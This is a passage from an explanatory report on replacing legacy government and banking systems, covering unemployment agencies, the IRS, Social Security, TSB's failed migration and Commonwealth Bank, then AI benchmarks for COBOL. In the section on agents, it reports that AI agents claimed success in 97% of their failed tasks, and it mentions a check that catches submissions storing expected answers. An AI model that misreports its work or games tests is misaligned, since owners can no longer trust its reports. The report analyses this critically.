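All eight states relied heavily on contractors, so their projects were at risk if a contractor could not do the job. Wyoming, Colorado, Arizona and North Dakota had earlier formed a consortium, with federal support, to build one system for all four. In 2016 they reported that their contractor could not deliver a working system to their satisfaction. Delays and legal disputes followed, the consortium broke up, and Wyoming was the only member left when it launched its system in 2019. Sharing a system spreads the cost, but the contractor has more to build because the system must handle four sets of business rules. States in a consortium can still get working systems. Mississippi, which belonged to another consortium, launched its benefit and tax systems in 2019.

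Pennsylvania's success is the most useful to study because the state's first attempt failed. In 2006 the state hired IBM to replace its unemployment systems for about $110 million. The contract ended in 2013, roughly $60 million over budget and without a working benefit system, and the state sued IBM, which denied the claims. The second attempt cost less than a third of the original price. It replaced only the benefits and appeals systems and left the newer tax system alone. The state also bought a product designed for unemployment offices instead of commissioning one from scratch. It planned to launch in autumn 2020 but postponed because of the pandemic, and the new system went into service in June 2021. The project counts as a success because it was finished and the system pays benefits, though some claimants had trouble using it in the first weeks. The smaller scope probably mattered most,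 but one state's experience isn't enough to separate its effect from that of the choice of product or contractor.

### The federal record

By February 2025, agencies had replaced three of the ten federal systems that GAO named in 2019, according to FedScoop. Those three belonged to the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the Defense Department. Four of the others had completion dates within the next few years, including September 2025 for the Education Department and 2026 for the Transportation Department. Two more were at least five years from completion, and the Department of Homeland Security had set no date. Three out of ten is a low completion rate after almost six years, but the other seven projects were unfinished rather than abandoned, so the failure rate was not 70%.

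Agencies' plans for replacing old systems are often incomplete. GAO expects a plan to give milestones, describe the work, and explain what will happen to the old system. The Defense and Energy departments had no plan at all for their systems on GAO's 2025 list. The Treasury's plan for a 59-year-old system did not cover what would happen to it. Seven projects were already under way with missing or incomplete plans. GAO asked Congress to require complete plans, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

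If nobody plans to shut down the old system, it can end up running alongside its replacement. In January 2015 the Internal Revenue Service began a programme to consolidate more than 60 systems for managing taxpayers' cases. More than ten years later it had not retired any of them, according to *Although Enterprise Case Management Modernization Has Begun* (2025), an audit by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for taxes. Keeping old systems in service also costs money. Walsh told Congress that delays at the Education Department would keep one of its old student aid systems running longer than planned, at an extra cost of at least $26.5 million.

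Walsh also linked delays to lost knowledge. OPM postponed two milestones for replacing its old financial system by a year, partly because its staff did not know enough about that system. At the IRS, a shortage of people who knew the old programming languages slowed the replacement of a tax system.

### The tax master file

For decades the IRS has been trying to replace the Individual Master File, its record of individual taxpayers' accounts. According to the National Taxpayers Union, it abandoned one replacement in 2009 and started another. By January 2023 the IRS had suspended two initiatives essential to the replacement and moved their staff to other work, so its 2030 target no longer applied. In April 2023, with new funding from Congress, it set a new target of fiscal 2028.

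The IRS chose to translate the central part of the system. By May 2024 it had converted assembly language and COBOL into Java and was testing the new processing engine, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024). It then decided not to switch before the 2025 tax filing season. Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) reported that the delay could cost up to that amount. But a fault during filing season could have affected millions of tax returns at once.

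The engine went into production in 2025, but in April 2026 the IRS said that more work remained (Government Executive, 2026). The master file is connected to hundreds of other IRS applications. One of them retrieves taxpayer data for more than 60,000 employees who use it daily, according to the Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. The IRS now has new code for the core calculations, a stage many replacements never reach, but it has not finished replacing the system. By translating the old code, the IRS avoided restating sixty years of tax rules, and it was willing to pay for a delay. As a result, the new code may contain rules nobody can explain, as the old code did.

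### Social Security's plan to finish in months

The Social Security Administration (SSA) began moving off COBOL in 2017 and expected it to take about five years, but stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to heise online's *DOGE apparently wants to replace COBOL at the US Social Security Fund*. A Wired article reposted by Reader Supported News in March 2025 reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, planned to complete the move in months. An SSA technologist quoted in the article feared invisible errors and omissions. Running the old and new systems in parallel is meant to catch such faults, but a schedule of a few months leaves no time to do this for a full year.

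Senators Warren and Wyden asked the agency's leadership for proper testing and safeguards, and pointed out that SSA already had a modernisation plan, updated a year earlier. Within weeks, the reported project had become slower and more expensive. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported a three-year, $1 billion upgrade with help from AI, according to Slashdot's *AI Tackles Aging COBOL Systems as Legacy Code Expertise Dwindles*. By September, insiders were saying that DOGE had ignored urgently needed upgrades, according to *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025).

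The agency's budget shows little sign of the quick replacement. A billion dollars over three years would be about $333 million a year, but the Social Security Administration's itemised technology spending for 2026 has no line for replacing the COBOL core. The closest item is $30 million for a "modern data layer" that standardises data and services across its systems. Some conversion work could fall under broad headings, such as $133 million for other product development, but even that full amount is well below $333 million. For 2027, the Social Security Administration's *FY 2027 President's Budget* allots about two-thirds of the non-staff technology budget to maintaining existing data centres, networks and phone systems.

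On 30 October 2026 SSA announced a Client Data System, which will let staff see a customer's earnings, benefits and other information in one place. Percival (2026), in *What Social Security's new system Means for your personal information*, found that the documents did not establish whether the new system would replace the older database of customer records. From the description, it resembles a wrapper more than a new core, because SSA seems to be improving what staff and customers see while leaving the programs that calculate benefits in place.

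### The claim that 70% of migrations fail

Vendors and consultants often say that about 70% of migration or modernisation projects fail. The number seems to have come from general management writing, not from a count of software migrations. In *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), Michael Hammer and James Champy gave what they called an unscientific estimate that 50% to 70% of companies that redesigned their business processes did not get the dramatic results they wanted. Later writers applied the 70% figure to organisational change of every kind. In 2011, the management scholar Mark Hughes examined five published versions of the claim and found no valid evidence for any of them.

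A similar figure for mainframes comes from Advanced, a company that sells modernisation services. It reported in 2020 that 74% of the organisations it surveyed had started a project to modernise an old system and failed to complete it. This is the share of organisations with at least one such failure, not the share of projects that failed. If ten organisations each complete four projects and abandon one, all ten count towards the figure, although 80% of the projects were completed. Advanced also had a commercial reason to stress how often customers fail without the right help.

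The public record doesn't contain a better percentage, because auditors choose troubled or important systems, many projects are still under way, and "failure" can mean cancellation, delay, extra cost or, as in Michigan, a finished system that treats people unlawfully. If the chance of failure in the earlier replacement formula were 70% instead of 30%, the example agency would need 3.3 attempts on average, and the expected cost of its $200 million project would rise from $286 million to $667 million. Waiting a year would then save about $26.7 million, which is still less than the $36 million a year that waiting costs if Navarrete's damage estimate is right. On that estimate, waiting would be cheaper only if the failure rate exceeded about 78%. An agency that counts only the $8 million in its own budget would wait whether the failure rate was 30% or 70%.

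## Core banking platforms and what bank migrations show

Unlike state benefit agencies, banks control their own spending and bear much of the cost when their systems fail. Many still haven't replaced their old systems, which suggests that public budgets aren't the main obstacle. The experience of two banks that did replace theirs helps to explain why others haven't.

### An account from one morning to the next

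A core banking platform holds a bank's accounts, posts transactions to them, and calculates interest and fees. Suppose Maria Lopez starts the day with $1,000 in her account and buys groceries for $60 by card. The card network sends her bank a request to approve the purchase. A traditional core checks her balance and reserves the $60, which leaves her $940 to spend. Her recorded balance stays at $1,000 until the shop claims its payment that evening. The same day, the bank receives a file containing an $800 payment to her from the state unemployment agency, and her landlord collects $1,500 in rent.

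Overnight, the platform closes the business day and posts these transactions in a fixed order. If it posts the benefit first, Lopez's balance never falls below its final $240. If it posts the groceries and the rent first, her balance drops to -$560, and the bank may charge her a fee even though the benefit arrived the same day.

The next program calculates interest. At 3.65% a year, $240 earns 2.4 cents a day, and the platform carries the fraction of a cent forward until it pays the interest at the end of the month. Later programs add up all the accounts, check the totals against the bank's books, send payment files to other banks and produce statements. Then the platform opens the next business day.

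Some newer cores post each transaction immediately, which became more important once people banked on their phones. Ian Narev, then chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, saw little point in offering mobile functions if customers had to wait 48 hours for transactions to take effect, according to Banking Day's *CBA on the IT edge*.

Cash machines, websites and apps also need balances while an older core is busy with its overnight run. A bank typically gives them a copy of the balances and reconciles it with the core afterwards. Each new channel adds more of these links. A merger adds a second core, often with different products and fee rules. The merged bank can move one set of accounts to the other core, which is expensive and risky, or keep both cores and add software that shows a customer's accounts together.

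People come to specialise in individual layers of a core banking system. At Commonwealth Bank, eight teams ran different parts of the system, and Simon Davies, the bank's head of core banking, said they "all spoke different and obscure languages", according to iTnews' *How CBA unlocked 90 percent of its customer and transaction data*.

### TSB leaves Lloyds

TSB is a British retail bank that had about 5.2 million customers in 2018. Lloyds Banking Group split it off in June 2014 but kept running its computer systems under a contract that could last until 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, described the Lloyds platform as "stable, resilient and scalable" in its *Final Notice* (2022).

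TSB wanted to leave the Lloyds platform anyway. The contract was temporary, TSB could not change the platform at the speed and price it wanted, and the regulator made TSB hold extra capital because it relied on a rival's computers. The Register (2019) reported that TSB was also paying Lloyds £200 million a year for hosting. The contract let TSB either have another supplier run a copy of the Lloyds platform or migrate to a different platform. In December 2014 an outside assessment recommended the copy.

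Three months later the Spanish bank Sabadell made a bid for TSB. Sabadell had already moved seven acquired banks onto its own platform, Proteo, and expected to save £160 million a year by moving TSB as well. But Proteo had only served Spanish banking, so Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, was to build and run a British version, Proteo4UK. TSB's staff described the bank's requirements in about 150 files, which the regulator compared to chapters of a book on how a bank works. The finished platform needed 221 applications, only 69 of which already existed in Proteo.

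TSB planned its migration backwards from a deadline of November 2017. It gave itself two years to build the platform and move the bank, although just building a new banking platform had never taken less than three years in Britain. In July 2017 the Prudential Regulation Authority warned that late testing could put pressure on TSB "to cut corners". TSB postponed the move that September and, before it had finished its new plan, publicly promised to migrate in early 2018. To keep to the new date, it overlapped stages of testing that it had meant to run one after another.

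TSB moved some services early, including cash machines and the mobile app, but planned to move most of the bank in a single weekend. A gradual move would have split customers between platforms that different companies ran, which would have been difficult and expensive, and TSB believed that Lloyds opposed it. Customers with several products would also have been unable to see them all together. But Lloyds was to shut off the old platform soon after the move, so TSB could not go back if the new one failed. The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board hired to investigate, concluded that TSB had not thought enough about the risks or other ways of migrating, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*.

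### Testing one data centre out of two

Proteo4UK ran in two data centres that shared the live work, so either could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together with a realistic number of simulated users. It had no separate test environment of that size, so the test would have used the live equipment and put cash machines out of service for three or four hours. SABIS proposed testing one centre while the other kept live services running. TSB's technology staff agreed informally and kept no record of the decision.

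They reasoned that if one centre could handle the load, two would handle it easily. That was true only if the two centres were configured the same way and the software that divided customers between them worked, and a test of one centre could check neither. After the migration, TSB found errors in the load balancer, which directs each customer to a centre, and in OpenAM, a component that manages access. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that TSB had missed a chance to find some of these errors. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how banks treat their customers, went further in its *Final Notice* (2022), concluding that the full test would likely have revealed the problem.

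Other safeguards had weakened too. TSB's trial with real accounts involved about 2,000 staff, or one person for every 2,600 customers. Executives asked the bank's risk team to finish its reviews two weeks before the migration, partly because the reviews were taking time from people who had to prepare for it. SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence in the platform while tests were unfinished, and TSB's chief information officer, who had previously run SABIS's Spanish company, told the board that it could rely on SABIS's confirmation. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier.

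### April 2018

TSB opened the new platform on the evening of Sunday 22 April. About 40 customers soon reported that they could see other people's finances in their online accounts, and at 7pm TSB shut down digital banking for seven hours. On Monday customers made about 900,000 attempts to log in. Only about 10% of attempts on the website succeeded, while the success rate on the mobile app rose from about 65% to 80% during the day. For customers who got in, 48% of payments on the app and 59% on the website failed.

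Customers phoned instead, but configuration errors had left TSB with only about a quarter of the lines it had planned. Those who reached the automated menu waited about 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. Branch staff had trouble reading cards, processing cheques and printing. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, digital banking stayed "unstable and almost unusable" until Thursday, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. Fraudsters exploited the confusion, and their attacks peaked at 70 times the normal level, Slaughter and May found.

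By April 2019 TSB had received 225,492 complaints, which the regulator attributed to the migration, and had paid £32.7 million in redress. TSB (2019) estimated that about a quarter of the complaints it had received by early that year would have come in without the migration. About 80,000 customers switched away from TSB in 2018, up from 50,000 the year before.

In December 2022 the two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, a figure that includes a 30% discount for settling, according to the Bank of England. The fine was a small part of the cost:

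| Cost to TSB | £ million |
|---|---|
| Preparing for the migration, 2018 only | 417.3 |
| Customer redress and the staff to handle it | 125.2 |
| Extra staff and advisers to repair the systems | 122.4 |
| Fraud and operational losses | 49.1 |
| Waived fees and other lost income | 33.5 |
| Fines | 48.7 |
| **Total** | **796.2** |

Lloyds contributed £318.3 million towards the move in 2018, which reduces the total to about £478 million. TSB also expected to recover £153 million from SABIS, but Sabadell owned both companies, so the payment would only move the loss within the group. Excluding fines, the costs that followed the migration came to £330.2 million, about two years of the savings Sabadell had hoped for.

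### Was old code to blame?

The regulators attributed the breakdown to configuration, capacity and coding faults in the new platform and the telephone and branch systems around it. The old platform had worked, and the data arrived safely. TSB (2019) stated that every account had moved "to the penny". Reconciling the balances alone would not have revealed the faults.

One fault does look like a lost business rule, a restriction in the old system that didn't make it into the new one, though the regulators do not trace the fault's origin. Some customers could see other people's finances. Most were linked to those people, for example through a power of attorney, and would normally have had that access only in a branch. The fault affected only 440 people, but it was the reason TSB shut down digital banking on the first night.

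TSB and its investigators disagreed about the main cause. TSB's board stressed that SABIS had built the two data centres to the same specification but configured them inconsistently. Slaughter and May concluded more broadly that neither the platform nor SABIS was ready. Slaughter and May's explanation fits better, because a mismatch between data centres doesn't account for the missing telephone lines or the trouble in branches. The board's explanation is also partly a criticism of TSB's own supervision, since the bank was responsible for checking its supplier's work.

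TSB couldn't verify that SABIS had built the infrastructure as designed, because it had agreed to accept configuration documents instead of design documents, and in February 2018 it decided that it didn't need the full set of those either. This also left TSB with less to work from when things broke. SABIS itself relied on 85 outside suppliers. TSB did not properly understand its system from the start, unlike the benefit agencies described earlier, which lost their understanding over decades.

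### Commonwealth Bank moves one product at a time

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in April 2008 that it would replace its core banking system with one from the German software company SAP. It expected to spend A$580 million over four years. In 2009 it added A$150 million to include two subsidiaries, and it later raised the total to A$1.1 billion and extended the deadline by a year, according to Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket*. That total was about 50% more than the A$730 million budgeted for the wider scope.

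The bank began with more than a million term deposits, according to iTnews' *Commonwealth Bank spends up on IT*. These were a sensible choice because customers rarely touch a term deposit before it matures, which gives the bank time to correct a mistake. By the time it announced the higher budget, the bank had moved some 10 million retail accounts and planned to move business accounts next and lending the year after, Computerworld's *Commbank IT modernisation spending tips $1.1b* reported. Narev told shareholders that all retail and business customers had their deposit and transaction accounts on the new platform, according to iTnews' *CommBank declares core bank overhaul complete* (2012). Commonwealth Bank (2013) counted the programme as finished in the year to June 2013, after six years.

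CIO (2013) reported that "high impact incidents" in the bank's computer systems fell from 400 in fiscal 2007 to 67 in fiscal 2013, and that incidents with a significant effect on customers fell from 48 to 1. The bank chose the categories and counted the incidents itself, and six years of other improvements probably contributed to the fall along with the new core. But the fall is large, and there is no sign of a breakdown like TSB's.

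Commonwealth Bank could proceed in stages partly because it controlled both the old and the new platform, while TSB's old platform belonged to a competitor. Commonwealth Bank also raised its budget and extended its deadline when the work took longer than planned. TSB postponed once, but then committed to another early date.

### The same bank moves again in 2025

In October 2025 Commonwealth Bank moved its core to Amazon's cloud service, according to w.media's *Commonwealth Bank completes full data and core migration to AWS cloud* (2025). The bank had replaced its old core software with an SAP system between 2008 and 2013, but that system also ran on a mainframe until the move.

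The second migration took 18 months, according to Commonwealth Bank's *Align, focus and believe* (2026). The platform supports 16 million active accounts and handles 40% of payments in the Australian economy. The bank allowed at most eight hours for the final switch, because customers expect to pay at any time, and it says other organisations of similar size had taken more than 30. It planned three full rehearsals and held five, and 54 groups of staff took part in testing. During the switch, the core was completely offline for three hours, and the bank says customers could still use its services.

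The bank also reports that if one site fails, another can now take over in less than two minutes. Its previous target was an hour and a half, though staff could switch sites in about 30 minutes in a rehearsal they had prepared for. Infrastructure costs fell by 30%, according to an iTnews report on a talk Davies gave at Amazon's own conference. Neither account gives the project's cost, so it is unclear how long the savings will take to cover that cost.

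This migration was easier than TSB's, because the bank moved from one version of SAP's software to a newer one and already knew its accounts well. All the figures come from the bank, which has an incentive to present the project favourably. Still, the bank could not have hidden a failure on TSB's scale in a system that handles 40% of a country's payments.

### Why banks kept old cores too

Companies kept COBOL because moving off it cost more than it gained, according to the magazine Increment. Chris Livesey of the software vendor Micro Focus told the magazine that after spending "millions and millions of dollars" a company would at best be "back to square one". He also recalled that when he joined a bank 27 years earlier, a manager told him the mainframe would soon be gone, but the bank was still running it in 2018.

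Replacement was the exception, even among large, profitable banks with similar customers. Commonwealth Bank's shareholder review (2013) described its new core as the only true 24-hour system among Australia's major banks. If that was accurate, its main competitors had not caught up, although they too could have afforded a replacement and had customers who wanted faster payments.

Bearing its own losses gives a bank reasons both to replace an old system and to wait. In the replacement formula, it has to count more of the damage the old system might cause, but also the damage from a failed switch. TSB's losses after the migration were almost four-fifths of what it spent on preparation that year, so failure can add a lot to the cost of a project. A state agency can leave more of the harm from a faulty new system with the public, as Michigan did with its false fraud findings. Banks don't pay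 for all the harm either. Many TSB customers spent hours trying to reach their money, and the most common payment for a complaint was £150.

Public budgets therefore cannot fully explain postponement. They better explain why government projects stop halfway. Wisconsin had to give up its rebuild after the federal government cancelled grants of $29 million. Commonwealth Bank's programme, by contrast, survived a near doubling of its cost and a change of chief executive. It cost A$1.1 billion over six years, or about A$183 million a year, which is less than 3% of the bank's A$7.1 billion profit in 2011–12. An owner with its own income can absorb an overrun that would end an agency's project, although, as TSB found, money doesn't guarantee success.

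Both banks also had a commercial reason to move. TSB was paying a competitor every year under a contract that would expire, and Commonwealth Bank wanted to attract customers with instant payments. A benefit office has no such reason, because claimants can't switch to another state for better service. Banks had weaker reasons to move if their old core was cheap to run and their customers weren't leaving.

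### The case for a well-kept mainframe

A bank that keeps its mainframe keeps programs that have calculated interest and fees correctly, or at least consistently, for decades. It can add apps and websites around them, and it avoids a migration failure like TSB's. On this view, banks should spend money on staff, testing and gradual improvement, and replace part of the system only for a specific reason.

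Many who make this case earn money from it, including IBM, Micro Focus and Bill Hinshaw of COBOL Cowboys. Dale Vecchio, who told Increment that the market was "a graveyard of mainframe transition disasters", worked for LzLabs, which sells software for running mainframe programs on ordinary hardware. He stood to gain if customers feared rewriting their programs but wanted to stop paying IBM. Amazon, SAP and Accenture, which all worked on Commonwealth Bank's move to the cloud, have a financial interest in the opposite case.

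The best evidence that an old core can be sound comes from people with nothing to sell. Britain's banking regulator described the Lloyds platform as stable, and TSB's customers were plainly worse off in the months after the bank left it. That doesn't prove that every old core is sound, because the regulator was describing one platform that a large bank maintained. Commonwealth Bank's incidents fell while its new core software was running on a mainframe, which is evidence that a mainframe can be a good place for a core. But the bank's later move to the cloud seems to have cut costs and recovery time, so the mainframe didn't remain the best choice.

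The case also depends on keeping the people who understand the system. Increment quotes a 2014 report in which the US Office of Personnel Management expected its mainframe costs to rise by 10% to 15% a year as experts retired. At that rate, costs double in five to seven years. Despite his business, Hinshaw advised moving some applications, starting with the smallest, where a failure would do the least damage. Commonwealth Bank began in roughly this way.

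Owners that migrate to a new system need the same knowledge as those that keep the old one. After the TSB failure, the Prudential Regulation Authority told banks to retain enough expertise to manage the risks of outsourcing, and not to depend on a single person for it. TSB took direct control of its IT operations from SABIS.

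## What AI can do with COBOL

AI models can now supply some of the knowledge that owners of old systems lack. They can explain a program to someone who will check the explanation much more easily than they can translate it and show that the new version makes the same payments as the old one.

### Explaining the code and mapping its connections

In the fictional benefit program, one line copies the weekly benefit into WORK-AMOUNT. A model given only the calculation might describe this as temporary storage, as a human newcomer would. If it is also given the data division, it can explain that the line drops the cents because WORK-AMOUNT has no decimal places.

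Kalmantic used LegacyCodeBench, a set of 200 real COBOL programs, to measure how accurate such explanations are. AI models write documentation for each program, and the benchmark checks their claims by running the program. For example, it could test the claim "a benefit above $400 becomes $400" by running the program with a wage of $900. General-purpose models scored 86% to 90%, and specialised COBOL tools 88% to 92%. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, so current ones probably do better. Even so, documentation with a few wrong claims is useful only to someone who will check it, because the wrong claims read as fluently as the right ones.

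Mapping dependencies needs less AI. Ordinary analysis software can list the programs that read a claim record or call one another. It has trouble when a program chooses which program to call while running, or when the link is outside the COBOL code, in the overnight schedule or in a file sent to a bank. A model can look for clues in scripts, file names and old memos, but the resulting list is incomplete and its links are only probable.

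IBM combines the two methods in its AI coding product for mainframes. According to *Enterprise Scale COBOL to Java Translation*, the product first analyses data definitions and the flow of control across an application, then gives the results to a model that translates the procedures. Splitting the work this way makes sense because a single missed link could make another program read Maria Lopez's wage from the wrong position.

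### Recovering rules and reasons

To turn a description of the code into a business rule, a model needs the law as well as the program, and an official has to confirm that the two match. For example, the description might be "the program copies the benefit into a four-digit field," and the rule "the agency rounds weekly payments down to a whole dollar under the 2010 savings law."

AI is well suited to the search, since it can compare every calculation with more statutes, manuals and letters than an agency could pay people to read. It might explain the exception for employer 4471, if someone has scanned the lawyer's file on the cannery settlement. Otherwise its explanation would only be a guess, for instance that the employer belonged to a special wage scheme. A plausible guess may be worse than no explanation, because the next programmer could take it as fact.

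An agency could instead have the model list every rule for which it finds no legal basis. That would give officials a manageable set of decisions, including whether to keep the cannery exception.

### Scarce examples and silent behaviour

Models learn programming languages from examples, but most COBOL is in private systems. For *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) gathered public COBOL files from GitHub to train a specialised model. After cleaning, they had 40,829 files and got 31,492 of them to compile, some only after an AI model had repaired them. The files that compiled contained about 38.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. StarCoder2, a general coding model, was trained on at least 3.3 trillion tokens, about 86,000 times as many. At roughly ten tokens a line, this public COBOL would amount to about four million lines, less than half the size of Wisconsin's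 unemployment system.

The team made up for the shortage by having GPT-4o translate Java programs into COBOL, then discarding translations that didn't compile or strayed too far from the original. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* introduced COBOLEval, a set of short exercises. The resulting model, COBOL-Coder, solved 49% of them at the first attempt, against 16% for GPT-4o. On another test, COBOLCodeBench, COBOL-Coder solved only about 4%.

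COBOL-Coder also read COBOL much better than it wrote it, correctly translating 84% of exercises from COBOL to Java but only 35% from Java to COBOL. That is encouraging for owners who want to leave COBOL. But an agency that wants to keep its mainframe and have AI amend the programs needs AI that writes COBOL well, which is the harder skill if newer models have the same weakness.

A model can know COBOL well and still miss what a program does silently, such as dropping the cents. Entin and colleagues describe an even less visible case, in which a program reads two pieces of text and prints "foo" if they match. When the user enters nothing, it still prints "foo", because the free compiler GnuCOBOL gives both variables the same starting value. That value isn't written anywhere in the program, so a model that translates line by line can easily leave it out.

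Mistakes in COBOL also often produce no error message. A program with a wrong field definition may run to the end and print an incorrect amount that looks normal because its format is correct, whereas a faulty Java program tends to stop with a message that points to the problem.

### Agents that fail without noticing

Silent errors are especially troublesome for AI agents, which work by trying something, reading the error messages and trying again. Factory, a company that sells coding agents, tested AI agents on hundreds of tasks in six groups of older languages, 46% of them in COBOL. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) reports that the best of 12 combinations of model and agent solved 42.5% of all tasks, and that the best score on the COBOL tasks was 34.8%. Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 were in COBOL.

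In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction as $275 instead of $125, which made the later totals wrong. The program ran, its output looked normal, and it passed 24 of 29 hidden tests. The agent moved on because it got no error message.

In 97% of failures, the agent concluded that it had solved the task. Suppose the best combination had the same rate and recognised all its successes. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would solve 425 and fail 575, but it would also report success on 558 of the failures. More than half of its 983 reported successes would be wrong. An owner therefore can't rely on an agent's own report that a change works.

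The most common failure was one wrong calculation in otherwise nearly correct code. Almost as often, the agent implemented the usual case and left out rare ones, which in the benefit program would mean omitting the cannery. Other attempts produced correct values in the wrong format, or a record one byte too short for the next program to accept.

In Factory's tests, agents rarely succeeded in moving COBOL programs to Java, Rust or C++, although they write all three languages well. COBOL's silent behaviour seems to explain this better than the target language does. Factory argues that the difficulty of a migration depends on the target language, because agents moved Fortran programs to C++ fairly successfully, but its COBOL results don't fit that argument.

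Factory has a commercial interest in the result, because it reports that its own agent did better than the model developers' agents when both used the same model. The test also only approximates CICS and other mainframe software, which probably makes it easier than real maintenance. But each agent had only one attempt, and the models are now out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second among the models in April with 38.7%, scored 17% on a different test that Vals AI ran later in the year. Its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 68% on that later test.

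### What the newest translation scores measure

In that later test, Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), each model has to rewrite 40 programs. Thirty are open-source tools in modern languages, and the model rewrites each one in four other languages. The other ten are COBOL systems, which it rewrites in Java. These include both open-source programs and systems that Vals AI built for the test, and they involve batch jobs, fixed file formats and text terminals.

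The model works offline with the original program to write a new version. The score is the share of hidden tests of the new version's behaviour that it passes. A separate check gives zero to any submission that merely wraps the original program or stores the expected answers.

On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best overall score at 69.8%. The COBOL systems count for only a quarter of that. Vals AI gives the overall score and the average for modern languages, and the COBOL score follows from them:

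```
COBOL = 4 × overall − 3 × modern languages
      = 4 × 69.83 − 3 × 69.8
      ≈ 70
```

The same calculation for other models gives a strange result:

| Model | Overall | Modern languages | COBOL to Java (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.2% | 67.6% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7% | 67.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.1% | 60.1% | 40% |
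| GPT 5.5 | 45.2% | 36.9% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 30.6% | 17.4% | 70% |

More than twenty of the 79 models score almost exactly 70% on COBOL, whether they are strong or weak at everything else, and none scores higher. Several others score close to 60%. The simplest explanation is that a capable model reproduces seven of the ten systems almost perfectly and scores zero on the other three. A fault in the tests or instructions seems more likely to be the cause than those three systems being too hard for every model, because it would be odd for such different models to stop at the same point.

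Vals AI has since replaced this version with version 1.1, which has revised tests and runs the models in a different agent framework. The COBOL scores from version 1 can't be used to rank the leading models and may understate what those models can do, but they show that many models, including some cheap ones, can now translate at least some small COBOL systems well.

An average also doesn't show how few translations are completely right. In the modern-language part, GPT-6 Astra passed at least half the hidden tests on 89 of 120 migrations, but only Claude Fable 5 reproduced any program in full, and it did so for 6 of the 120. A benefit agency needs every payment to be right, so the number of perfect migrations matters more to it than the average.

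On 19 October 2026, OpenAI reported two tests of its own in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*. In one, a model has to build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. In the other, it has to move an existing COBOL program to another language without changing what it does. Smith reported that the newest models "mostly pass". OpenAI designed the tests and sells the models, but it acknowledges that owners face difficulties, including incomplete documentation and important rules that survive only in the code.

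IBM uses an AI model to grade its COBOL translations. On 20 programs from GenAPP, a sample insurance application, and 10 customers' applications, its translation product had a median score above 75% for function. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes a broader IBM system that combines automatic checks with AI judges. These can find many faults with little effort, but a judge that isn't told about a silent rounding rule will approve a translation that omits it. Running the original program and its translation on the same claims and getting the same results is stronger evidence that the translation is correct.

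### Finding the cases that differ

Entin and colleagues use symbolic execution to find rare rules that a random sample of claims can miss. This technique treats each input as an unknown, works out the conditions for each path through the program, and solves for input values that meet them.

The benefit program has two conditions, whether the employer is 4471 and whether the benefit exceeds $400, so there are four paths:

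| Employer | Wage | Benefit before ceiling | Payment without children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | $600.00 | $300.00 | $300 |
| Other | $850.50 | $425.25 | $400 |
| 4471 | $600.00 | $330.00 | $330 |
| 4471 | $800.00 | $440.00 | $400 |

A random four-digit employer number would be 4471 about once in 10,000 tries, but symbolic execution finds it immediately. But these four claims would not detect a translation that fails to drop the cents, because every payment is already a whole dollar. A wage of $601 would reveal the error, since the old program pays $300 and the new one would pay $300.50. The team therefore needs to test varied amounts as well as every path.

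Entin and colleagues' SEDCoT method automates some of this. A model translates the COBOL into C, and the software runs both versions on tests generated by symbolic execution and tests written by a model. It sends any mismatches back to the model for repair. If repair keeps failing, the software cuts the input down to the part that causes the failure, which makes the fault easier to find.

On 319 small public programs, with about 500 test cases for each, SEDCoT was at least 12% more accurate than the best earlier methods. Large systems are harder because each added condition can double the number of paths. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions allow more than a billion combinations. Testing at that scale can make equivalence very likely but can't prove it.

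GnuCOBOL translates COBOL into C nearly exactly without AI. It follows fixed rules and passes 9,700 of the 9,748 tests in a standard suite for the language. But it turned one simple program into 283 lines of C, plus two supporting files, where a person would need about 20 lines. Language models write readable code but make more mistakes. An owner who only wants the program to run elsewhere may prefer the fixed rules, but one whose staff must change it later needs readable code, and so has to find and fix the model's mistakes.

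### Years, quarters and finished migrations

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that AI could cut the time needed to modernise COBOL systems from years to quarters. IBM's shares fell 13%, which shows that investors took the threat to its mainframe business seriously, but isn't evidence of how long a migration takes.

In response to such claims, IBM says that translating the language captures almost none of the real complexity. *COBOL still runs critical business systems* (Nordqvist, 2026) likewise argues that the system is harder to replace than the language. Both companies have products to sell, and IBM sells products that suit both sides of the argument. It offers AI translation from COBOL to Java, and in September 2026 it released COBOL Elevate for gradual modernisation on the mainframe.

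Anthropic's estimate is plausible for reading and translating code, where AI saves the most time, but less plausible for replacing a whole system. The Internal Revenue Service had converted the core of its tax system to Java by May 2024 but still had work to do almost two years later. Commonwealth Bank took 18 months to move to a newer version of software it already used. An agency that runs its old and new systems side by side through every quarterly and yearly job needs a full year for that alone, even if AI helps it investigate mismatches faster.

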